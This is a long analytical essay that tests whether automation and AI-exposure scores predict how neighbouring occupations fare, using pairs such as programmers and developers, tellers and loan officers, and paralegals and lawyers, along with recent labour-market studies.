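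The right measures for the computer era are those of routine work and software exposure, but they also have hindsight problems. GPT-4.1 classed all the 1977 tasks of typists and tellers as routine for Autor and Thompson, but it had learned from text written long after computers took over much of that work. Even with that hindsight, the classification would have been a poor guide to employment for three decades, because the number of tellers kept growing until about 2007 while typists disappeared.

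The computer-era measures are also inconsistent with each other. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, found a negative correlation between Webb's software scores and Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's older measure of computer use. One measure could easily rank a pair of occupations correctly while the other reverses the order.

### Nine pairs with published scores

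Frey and Osborne gave a probability of automation for each of their 702 occupations, so readers can compare any two neighbours. The table lists the occupation with the higher probability first. If the probabilities were a guide, that occupation should have lost more jobs. The counts for 2008–18 and the figure for typists come from a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics study.

| Pair | Probabilities | Gap | Change in jobs | Years | Order |
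|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers / application developers | 0.48 / 0.042 | 0.44 | −41% / +83% | 2008–18 | Right |
| Telemarketers / customer service representatives | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.44 | −51% / +32% | 2008–18 | Right |
| Medical transcriptionists / court reporters | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.39 | −45% / −9% | 2008–16 | Right |
| Accounting clerks / inventory clerks | 0.98 / 0.64 | 0.34 | −31% / +175% | 1980–2018 | Right |
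| Prepress technicians / graphic designers | 0.97 / 0.082 | 0.89 | −64% / +40% (staff of specialist firms) | 1987 to about 2007 | Right |
| Tellers / loan officers | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0 | −39% / about 0% | 2011–25 | Tied |
| Secretaries / typists | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.15 | −7% (2008–16) / −80% (1999–2018) | Mixed | Reversed |
| Paralegals / lawyers | 0.94 / 0.035 | 0.91 | +14% / +9% | 2008–18 | Reversed |
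| Real estate agents / travel agents | 0.86 / 0.099 | 0.76 | −5% / −1% | 2010–16 | Little divergence |

In three other historical pairs, both occupations have the same score. Pilots and flight engineers share a probability of 0.18, and interpreters and translators share 0.38. Heart surgeons and cardiologists both belong to "physicians and surgeons", which has a probability of 0.0042.

The 2013 forecast put five pairs in the right order, but part of the evidence for that record predates it. Most of the fall in accounting clerks and prepress technicians came before 2013, and the counts for the other three pairs start in 2008. Medical transcriptionists were also among the 70 occupations that experts labelled by hand. The experts marked the occupation as automatable, so its score mostly reflects that judgement.

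Automation may not have been the main cause in the remaining two pairs. The Bureau attributes the fall in programmer employment mostly to offshoring, and the fall in telemarketer employment mostly to "do not call" registers and caller ID. Reclassification may also account for part of the gap between programmers and developers.

Paralegals and lawyers have the widest gap in the table, and the experts labelled both by hand. Frey and Osborne reasoned that software for searching documents would replace paralegals but make lawyers more productive, since a lawyer's work also takes creativity and social skill. Instead, the number of paralegals grew faster than the number of lawyers. The Bureau expects paralegals to keep taking over tasks from legal secretaries and junior lawyers, so work from neighbouring occupations may have made up for whatever the software took away. Frey and Osborne's prediction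 could still prove right, since they gave no firm date, only "perhaps over the next decade or two", which runs to 2033.

The table covers different years for secretaries and typists, but this doesn't affect the conclusion, because a fall of 80% is so much larger than one of 7%. The score of 0.96 is for general secretaries. Medical secretaries scored 0.81, the same as typists, and legal secretaries scored 0.98. The Bureau's projections put medical and legal secretaries in the same order.

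Travel agents got a very low probability of automation, 0.099, just after a decade in which 39% of their jobs disappeared. Their number has barely changed since 2010, so rating the remaining jobs as safe was reasonable. If the comparison started in 2000, this would be the worst reversal in the table. The low score for desktop publishers, 0.16, was more clearly wrong, because the occupation was already shrinking and has now almost disappeared.

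Frey and Osborne warned about several of these problems. They did not try to account for wages, the price of equipment, regulation or public resistance, or for how productivity gains would affect employment in different occupations. Their estimates therefore leave out demand and rules, two of the main reasons neighbouring occupations have fared differently.

### Pay

Pay fits the probabilities no better than employment does. These are changes after inflation.

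| Pair | Probabilities | Change in pay | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks / inventory clerks | 0.98 / 0.64 | +39% / −13% | 1980–2018 |
| Tellers / loan officers | 0.98 / 0.98 | +21% / −8% | 2010–25 |
| Medical transcriptionists / court reporters | 0.89 / 0.50 | −21% / −2% | 2010–24 |

Frey and Osborne didn't forecast pay for individual occupations, but they found that occupations with a high probability of computerisation tended to pay less, and they expected computers to replace mainly low-wage work. Reading a high probability as a warning about pay would have been right for the transcriptionists but wrong for the accounting clerks, whose pay rose as computers took over their simpler tasks.

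### Occupations that others called vulnerable

The Bureau's 2022 study collected the occupations that four widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk, then looked up what happened to them. The writers had picked these occupations because they expected them to shrink, not because the jobs had already shrunk, so the list includes some that grew.

The Bureau could follow 27 of these occupations in its statistics. Earlier computers had little effect on ten of them, including truck drivers and interpreters, so a fall in those occupations would point to newer technology such as robots and machine learning. Earlier waves of computing had affected the other 17, including programmers and cashiers. For each of the 27, the study compared growth in 1999–2009 with growth in 2008–18 and with the Bureau's projections.

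Together the 27 occupations grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2018, a rise of 7.5%, slightly more than the 6.6% for all occupations. The ten exposed mainly to newer technology grew 13.9%, and the 17 with a longer history of computing grew 2.7%. Data entry keyers (down 66%) and switchboard operators (down 71%) are among the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018. The Bureau concludes that most of the big declines came from established technologies whose effects took decades. A test that covers only five or ten years can therefore miss a slow decline.

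The study also treats Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses over 20 years. On that reading, an occupation would have to shrink by about a quarter every decade. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. This is a good answer to the headlines, but Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost. The study's counts stop in 2018, so they don't cover the effects of language models.

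### How official projections did

The Bureau had projected that these occupations together would grow 7.8% between 2008 and 2018. That was almost exactly what happened, mostly because errors for individual occupations cancelled out. For the 26 occupations with both figures, the projection missed by about 15 percentage points on average. The Bureau expected 17% more surgeons but counted 30% fewer. It expected slightly fewer labourers who move goods by hand, but their number rose 28%.

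Comparing neighbouring occupations is a harder test than checking a total, because errors can't cancel in the same way. The Bureau's study has figures for both occupations in three of the pairs in the earlier table.

| Occupation | Actual, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Application developers | +72% | +34% | +83% |
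| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Paralegals | +40% | +26% | +14% |
| Lawyers | +20% | +13% | +9% |

The Bureau's projections had all three pairs in the right order, including paralegals and lawyers, which Frey and Osborne reversed. But they greatly understated the gaps in the other two pairs. The projected gap between programmers and developers was 37 points, and the actual gap was 125. Frey and Osborne had complained that official projections lag behind technology, and the outcomes for programmers and telemarketers partly support that criticism.

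The first column suggests a simpler forecast, that whichever neighbour grew faster in the last decade will grow faster in the next. This gets all three pairs right, and it also favours loan officers over tellers, whom Frey and Osborne rated equally. It fails for travel agents and real estate agents, since travel agents did much worse in the 2000s and slightly better afterwards. It would also have missed the turning point for tellers, and the choice of pairs makes it look more accurate than it is, because people remember the divergences that lasted a long time. But an exposure index ought to beat this forecast before anyone uses the index to choose between two similar jobs, and Frey and Osborne's doesn't on these pairs.

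### Accuracy across all occupations

The economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland also tested the probabilities on the whole labour market, comparing them with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, a fair period for the test. Their paper, *Behind the headline number*, advises against relying on the probabilities and objects most to the subjective choice of which occupations counted as fully automatable. In a short article about the work, Coelli and Borland (2019) call the predictions "anything but accurate".

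A later test is more favourable to Frey and Osborne's ratings. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) sorted occupations into Frey and Osborne's high, moderate and low risk groups and followed them from 2019 to 2024. Employment did worse in the high and moderate groups than in the low group, while pay rose in all three. Some of the difference in employment may come from lockdowns, because the pandemic fell in the middle of those years and hit shops and restaurants hard, and Frey and Osborne rated cashiers at 0.97 and waiters at 0.94.

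Frank and colleagues used a more direct measure of job loss. State unemployment offices record the last occupation of everyone who claims benefits. For each state and month from 2010 to 2020, the researchers divided the number of claimants from each occupational group by the total of those claimants and the people still employed in the group. If a state has 5,000 claimants from office jobs and 95,000 people working in them, that group's unemployment risk is 5%.

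They then checked how well a dozen published scores predicted this risk. A typical pair of scores shared only about 7% of their variation, and the most similar pair was Webb's scores for AI and for software.

| What predicts unemployment risk | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| The best single score | 10.7% |
| All the scores combined | 29.8% |
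| Education, skills, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Those factors plus all the scores | 75.5% |

Frank and colleagues combined the scores with a regression that weights each one and can drop those that add nothing. They argue that each score captures a different part of exposure, so relying on any single one is misleading.

The 29.8% is not the share of unemployment that technology caused. Several scores have negative weights in the combined model, including the one for language models, so more exposure sometimes goes with less unemployment. The scores can also improve the model's predictions by reflecting other features of a group of occupations, such as how physical or seasonal the work is. The model also fails the fair test in one respect, because it predicts unemployment in a decade that ended before ChatGPT partly from ratings of what language models can do. Frank and colleagues acknowledge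 that they applied every score to the whole period, regardless of when it was published, and that they haven't shown cause and effect.

### Predicting across the economy and between neighbours

For neighbouring occupations, the bigger limitation is that unemployment risk is available only for 22 broad groups, such as office workers or computer workers. In five of the nine pairs, both occupations are in the same group: programmers and developers, typists and secretaries, accounting and inventory clerks, paralegals and lawyers, and travel agents and real estate agents. Each of these pairs therefore has only one outcome, and no model of these data could tell the two occupations apart.

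More detailed data might not solve the problem, because an index can predict very well across the economy and still fail on every pair of neighbouring occupations. Here is an invented example with eight occupations.

| Neighbours | Exposure scores | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Two nursing jobs | 10 / 20 | +18% / +22% |
| Two building trades | 30 / 40 | +8% / +12% |
| Two sales jobs | 60 / 70 | −12% / −8% |
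| Two clerical jobs | 80 / 90 | −22% / −18% |

The scores explain 90% of the variation in job growth. But in all four pairs the more exposed occupation did better, the opposite of what the index predicted. The index works because occupations such as nursing and clerical work differ greatly in many ways at once. Neighbouring occupations are alike in most of these ways, and the remaining differences are often in things the index doesn't measure, such as licensing or customers' habits.

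Unemployment is also a different outcome from divergence. An occupation can shrink for years as people retire, without anyone claiming benefits, and a growing one can have high turnover. Frank and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.13) between an occupational group's share of employment and its unemployment risk. In Nebraska, both rose for computer and mathematical occupations.

### How little nine pairs can show

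Seven of the nine pairs have different probabilities and a clear difference in outcome, and Frey and Osborne had five of them in the right order. Coin tosses would do at least that well 23% of the time. For the accounting clerks, prepress technicians and typists, most of the change came before 2013. Without those three pairs, three of the remaining four are in the right order, and coin tosses would do at least that well 31% of the time. They would get all four right one time in 16.

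The choice of pairs is a worse problem than their number. Most pairs are on the list because the two occupations diverged. We can therefore use the list to find divergences that an index missed, but it contains very few false alarms, where neighbours with very different scores fared much the same. Travel agents and real estate agents look like a false alarm after 2010, because their scores differ by 0.76 but there was almost no difference in what happened to jobs. That pair is on the list only because of what happened to travel agents in the previous decade.

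## Neighbouring occupations since ChatGPT

Of the nine pairs, computer programmers and software developers are the most directly exposed to language models, because people use AI heavily for writing code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn developers' designs into instructions a computer can follow, then test the program and fix its errors. Developers ask customers what they need, design the software and plan how its parts will fit together. The United States had 121,200 programmer jobs in 2024, and the Bureau projects that number will fall 6% by 2034. It expects companies to automate repetitive programming, partly with AI, and to shift some of the more skilled programming to other workers, such as developers. If so, the occupation that deals with customers would take over programming, much as graphic designers took over typesetting.

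The outlook for developers is much better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, puts their number at 1,717,800 in 2025 and projects 10% more by 2035.

### Why the counts disagree

Other sources give very different totals. *Computer Programmers salary* republishes the Bureau's employer survey for May 2024, and Wagedex republishes it for May 2025. FRED has the household survey's count of full-time programmers. Data USA's *Computer programmers* and *Software developers* use a larger Census Bureau survey. Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) gives a monthly count of developers.

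| Source | Programmers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment projections | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Employer survey | 109,870 (May 2024), 92,230 (May 2025) | 1,687,890 (May 2025) |
| Household survey | 352,000 (2025, full-time employees) | 2.5 million (February 2026) |
| Data USA | 297,506 (2024) | 2,019,249 (2024) |

The first two rows differ because the projections include self-employed people, who hold 6% of programmer jobs, and the employer survey leaves them out.

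The household survey counts nearly four times as many programmers as employers report, but only about one and a half times as many developers. This is probably because many people who write code call themselves programmers while their employers list them as developers or under another computer title.

The official distinction between the two jobs may also be too sharp. The Bureau acknowledges that their duties overlap in some businesses and that some developers write code themselves. Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found stronger signs of overlap in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026). O\*NET doesn't rate how important programming is to developers. Crane and Soto estimated a rating from O\*NET's list of developers' tasks, and it was fairly low because the list is mostly about designing software and meeting clients. But developers who described their own duties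 in a survey were hands-on coders. An exposure index that relies on O\*NET's list will therefore tend to understate how much of a developer's work AI can do.

### An older decline and a change of title

Programmers were losing jobs long before ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) puts their number at just over 300,000 in 1980 and above 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom. In the household survey, the number working full time fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007, according to FRED. The Bureau attributed later losses mostly to offshoring. Whether the decline has sped up since ChatGPT depends on the starting year of the comparison.

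| Period | Full-time programmers | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2021 | 689,000 to 387,000 | −2.7% |
| 2021–2025 | 387,000 to 352,000 | −2.3% |
| 2000–2022 | 689,000 to 422,000 | −2.2% |
| 2022–2025 | 422,000 to 352,000 | −5.9% |

The decline has continued at its old pace if measured from 2021, but has more than doubled in speed if measured from 2022, when technology companies were still hiring after the pandemic. The surveys also differ for the latest year, with the household count rising 8% between 2024 and 2025 and the employer count falling 16%. Some of the employer count's fall may have happened earlier, since that survey pools three years of responses.

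Part of the decline in programmers could come from workers being retitled as developers, and adding the two occupations together gives a rough test. In Data USA's figures, programmers fell from 427,639 in 2018 to 297,506 in 2024, while developers rose from 1,148,560 to 2,019,249, so the total rose 47%. Retitling could account for the entire loss of about 130,000 programmers, but only about 15% of the gain of about 871,000 developers. It could account for more of that gain if new programmers replaced some of those who were retitled.

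The median programmer earned $100,390 in May 2025. According to Wagedex, that was 16% more than in May 2019, while the median occupation's pay rose 24.5%. After inflation, programmers' pay fell about 8%. Fewer jobs and lower pay suggest falling demand for programmers, but reclassifying the best-paid ones as developers would also have reduced both.

### Why the number of developers kept rising

Bessen puts the number of US developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. He explains this with the same demand model he applied to cloth. He measured productivity by dividing US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. Productivity grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while output grew about 9.3% a year. Because output grew faster than productivity, companies needed more developers.

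Productivity here is output divided by the number of developers, so whenever that number rises, output must have grown faster than productivity. The figures therefore describe the growth in jobs but don't independently explain it. If lower prices alone had raised demand, the figures would imply an elasticity of about 1.5 (1.06 to the power of 1.5 is roughly 1.09). But companies also bought more software for other reasons, including the rush to build AI products, and Bessen's report doesn't separate these from the response to price.

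The growth rates are also hard to reconcile with the headcount. Output growth of 9.3% and productivity growth of 6.0% imply about 3% more developers a year, but an increase of 400,000 on a base of about 2.1 million works out to more than 5% a year. Monthly counts from household surveys fluctuate, which may explain some of the difference. Bessen calls the productivity data preliminary.

His longer-term data are more persuasive. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, as programmers got cloud computing, automated testing and open-source code, yet the number of developers grew throughout. In case studies, AI raises developers' productivity by 30%, 50% or more, which is less than that earlier gain. He expects job losses only if customers run out of new uses for software or if companies can make it without people. He thinks neither is close, because people still have to design new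 products and check that the software does what it was designed to do. The second could change much faster than the first, since it depends on AI and not on customers.

### The slowdown in coding jobs

Crane and Soto studied a wider group, which they call coders. It consists of every occupation whose O\*NET importance rating for programming is above a set level, plus developers. The group makes up about 3.7% of US employment and includes database administrators, network administrators and some scientists. They compared its growth before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

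Coders work mostly in certain industries, and those industries did badly in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates began to rise in March, people went back to spending money offline, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. To remove such effects, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. If half of all coders work in an industry that grows 4% and half in one that doesn't grow, coder employment should rise 2%. If it falls 1%, the three-point gap comes from something specific to coders.

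| Industries | Coder growth a year before ChatGPT | After | Slowdown not explained by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points |
| Those where over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points |

Over three years, a slowdown of three percentage points a year adds up to about 500,000 coder jobs that employers didn't create. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed that many jobs, because many of the people who might have filled them would have found other work, and some may now use their coding skills under another title, such as manager.

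The method gave a sensible result when tested on bank tellers from 1980 onwards. The number of tellers was flat, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank employment. So the method can detect that a technology is replacing workers even when their occupation isn't shrinking.

The control is less effective against over-hiring. It accounts for companies hiring too many people of every kind during the pandemic, since the correction would have left coders' share unchanged. But if they hired too many engineers in particular, cutting back would have looked like a shock to coders. A tax change poses a similar problem. From 2022 companies had to deduct research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over several years instead of at once. Crane and Soto are somewhat reassured that the slowdown was nearly as large outside the technology industries, where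 both explanations should matter less.

The timing is ambiguous too. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which fits gradual adoption by firms. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Coders had also been losing about one point a year within their industries before then. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. They found no break in coders' average pay.

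These results are compatible with Bessen's, because growth slowed from 4.9% to 1.0% but stayed positive. If developers grew by more than 400,000 while coders as a whole barely grew, other coding occupations must have shrunk, as programmers did. Hiring by AI companies is too small to matter much, since even on a generous count they employ under 2% of US coders.

### The rebound in job postings

Job postings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then began to recover. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US postings for software development rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level in mid-2026, which implies that they were about 37% below it at their low point.

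The recovery began around when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software on request. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the coincidence hard to ignore but warns that correlation isn't causation. Few companies could have changed their hiring plans within weeks of the release. Interest rates had also come down from their peak, and a market that has fallen by more than half often recovers somewhat on its own.

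In the same data, the link between exposure and hiring changed quickly. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but between May 2025 and May 2026, postings in those occupations recovered most. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI reduces vacancies or increases them, depending on the starting year.

Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the net increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (the two groups overlap). The increase may not have lasted at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses data on openings at more than 9,000 of them, reported in November 2026 that demand for engineers had stalled, while demand for product managers, who decide what a product should do, was strong. Product managers and engineers work on the same products, so they may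 turn out to be another pair of neighbouring occupations that fare differently because of AI.

### Translators and web developers on freelance platforms

Freelance markets react faster than payrolls because clients buy one project at a time. Qiao, Rui and Xiong studied translators and web developers on the same freelance platform, comparing both with construction designers because ChatGPT could barely help with the designers' work. After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9% fewer jobs and their earnings fell by about 30%, while web developers accepted about 6% more jobs and earned about two-thirds more.

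Qiao and his co-authors explain the difference with what they call an inflection point. While AI is too weak to do a job alone, improvements help workers by making them more productive. Once AI is good enough for customers to use directly, further improvements take work away. On this view, translation had passed the point by 2022 and web development had not. The theory would be hard to refute with these two occupations, since the researchers themselves decided which side of the point each was on. The earnings figure for web developers also needs caution, because six percent more jobs can't produce two-thirds more income unless the average job became much bigger or a few freelancers won very large contracts.

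*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found no such gain for web developers. It compared postings on a large freelance platform for work that ChatGPT could do with postings for more manual work, such as video and audio services. In the eight months after the launch, postings fell by about 30% for writing and about 21% for software, app and web development, relative to the manual work. The two studies use different comparison groups, and this one counts jobs that clients advertised, while the other counts jobs that freelancers accepted. Both results could hold if clients posted fewer small jobs while established developers won more of the rest. Both studies found that language work did worse than web development.

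Both studies use data from no later than 2023, so they can't show whether the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 reversed any gain. If the inflection theory is right, better models should eventually harm web developers rather than help them. The Bureau has lowered its growth projection for web developers from 9.0% for 2023–33 to nearly 4% for 2025–35, according to TechInformed. Those projections mostly cover employees, so freelancers may fare differently.

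### Younger and older workers in the same occupation

Official counts of developers combine beginners with people who have twenty years' experience, though employment in the two groups seems to have diverged. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in employment among young developers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford had already found, in records from the payroll company ADP, that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost the same amount between late 2022 and July 2025. Older developers at the same firms did not see a similar fall. Across all the more exposed occupations in the Stanford data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 12% relative to the least exposed occupations.

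Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tested the age split with the household survey. They divided O\*NET's tasks into about 99,000 smaller steps. Three language models rated each step for how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether people kept an advantage because the step needed physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. The models did this for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the agents of 2026. Dominski and colleagues then compared how much each occupation's score had risen with what happened to its workers between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026.

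For each extra 12 points of exposure, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. Total employment fell by about 2%, which is within the margin of error and about what the loss of young workers alone would produce. Unemployment among young workers didn't rise. Since the survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, this suggests that employers hired fewer beginners rather than laying off more of them. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5%, though unemployment among graduates of all ages rose by about half a percentage point.

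Researchers have proposed several other explanations for the fall in young workers. Remote work is the most serious, because it overlaps heavily with AI exposure and makes beginners harder to train. Dominski and colleagues repeated their estimate, adjusting for these explanations.

| Comparison | Change in workers under 30 per 12 points of exposure |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 2023 to 2026 | −8.2% |
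| Similar three-year periods ending before ChatGPT | −0.7% |
| Three-year periods ending in 2025 | −4.4% |
| Without computer and mathematical occupations | −8.5% |
| Allowing for each occupation's mix of industries | −6.6% |
| Only against others in the same broad occupational group | −9.7% |
| Allowing for the level of remote work and its change | −4.7% |

The tech slump explains little of the decline, since the estimate hardly changes without the computer occupations. Interest rates and over-hiring can't easily explain it either if they affected everyone in a broad occupational group alike, because the decline is at least as large within groups. Remote work could account for almost half of it. After adjustment for remote work, the estimate is only weakly significant, and with one alternative measure of remote work it isn't significant at all. The estimate is also about half as large for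 periods ending in 2025, so its size depends on the two quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to separate the effect of AI agents from anything else that happened early that year. Studies of administrative records in the Nordic countries have found little effect on young workers.

Office and administrative jobs employ 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2%, even though their exposure rose most. The estimates show a decline for young people without a degree, but the estimate for young graduates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

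This is hard to reconcile with the 20% fall among young developers. The age bands differ, and a fall among people aged 22 to 25 could be hidden in a group that runs to 29. The household survey also interviews few young developers in any one quarter, while the payroll records cover millions of workers but only at firms that use ADP. The payroll records are better for studying a single occupation at a single age, but the household survey is better for judging whether developers are typical, and it suggests that the bigger losses are in call centres and offices.

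### What the scores say about these pairs

Most current indices barely separate programmers from developers. Crane and Soto checked two of them, the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and Anthropic's first data on the use of Claude. The two indices differ on half of the workers in the most exposed fifth, but each puts more than 98% of coders there. Dominski and colleagues rank all 451 occupations by how much their exposure has risen, which gives a finer comparison. The employment row below uses the household figures already given.

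| | Programmers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability of automation (2013) | 0.48 | 0.042 |
| Rise in AI exposure, in points | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| Workers who say they use generative AI at work | 81% | 79% |
| Change in employment since 2022 | −17% | about +19% |

Exposure scores correctly rank programmers as more affected than developers, but they explain very little of the gap in employment. Programmers' exposure rose 7.6 points more than developers'. At the rate Dominski and colleagues estimated for all workers, that would reduce programmers' relative employment by a little over 1% in three years, but the actual difference was around 36 points. Adoption can't explain the gap either, because workers in both occupations use AI about equally. Frey and Osborne's estimates for the two occupations were much further apart, but programmers had already been losing jobs for over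 a decade when they made them.

The ratings used by Dominski and colleagues account for trust, legal authority and expert judgement, which most indices leave out. These factors don't help much in comparing the two occupations, because no law reserves software design for people and both work for the same customers. The ratings don't cover which occupation decides what to build and which takes instructions from the other.

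Exposure to AI only partly matches the projections for secretaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects 4.2% more medical secretaries, 1.6% fewer general secretaries and 5.8% fewer legal secretaries. The exposure figures that Manning and Aguirre used were 62%, 59% and 75% respectively. Legal secretaries have the highest exposure and the largest projected fall, but medical secretaries are projected to grow in number despite being slightly more exposed than general secretaries. Early data show a similar pattern. Eighteen occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI lost 0.2% of their jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Some kinds of secretary were among the biggest losers, but the number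 of medical secretaries grew quickly.

In August 2026 the Bureau published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sort occupations into four broad groups based on several outside measures of what AI can do and how people use it. TechInformed notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, though the Bureau expects the first occupation to shrink 5% by 2035 and the second to grow.

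These projections are weak evidence about AI because the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, and it adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. Even so, its growth forecast for developers has fallen with each annual edition, from 17.9% for 2023–33 to 15.8% for 2024–34 and 10.2% for 2025–35.
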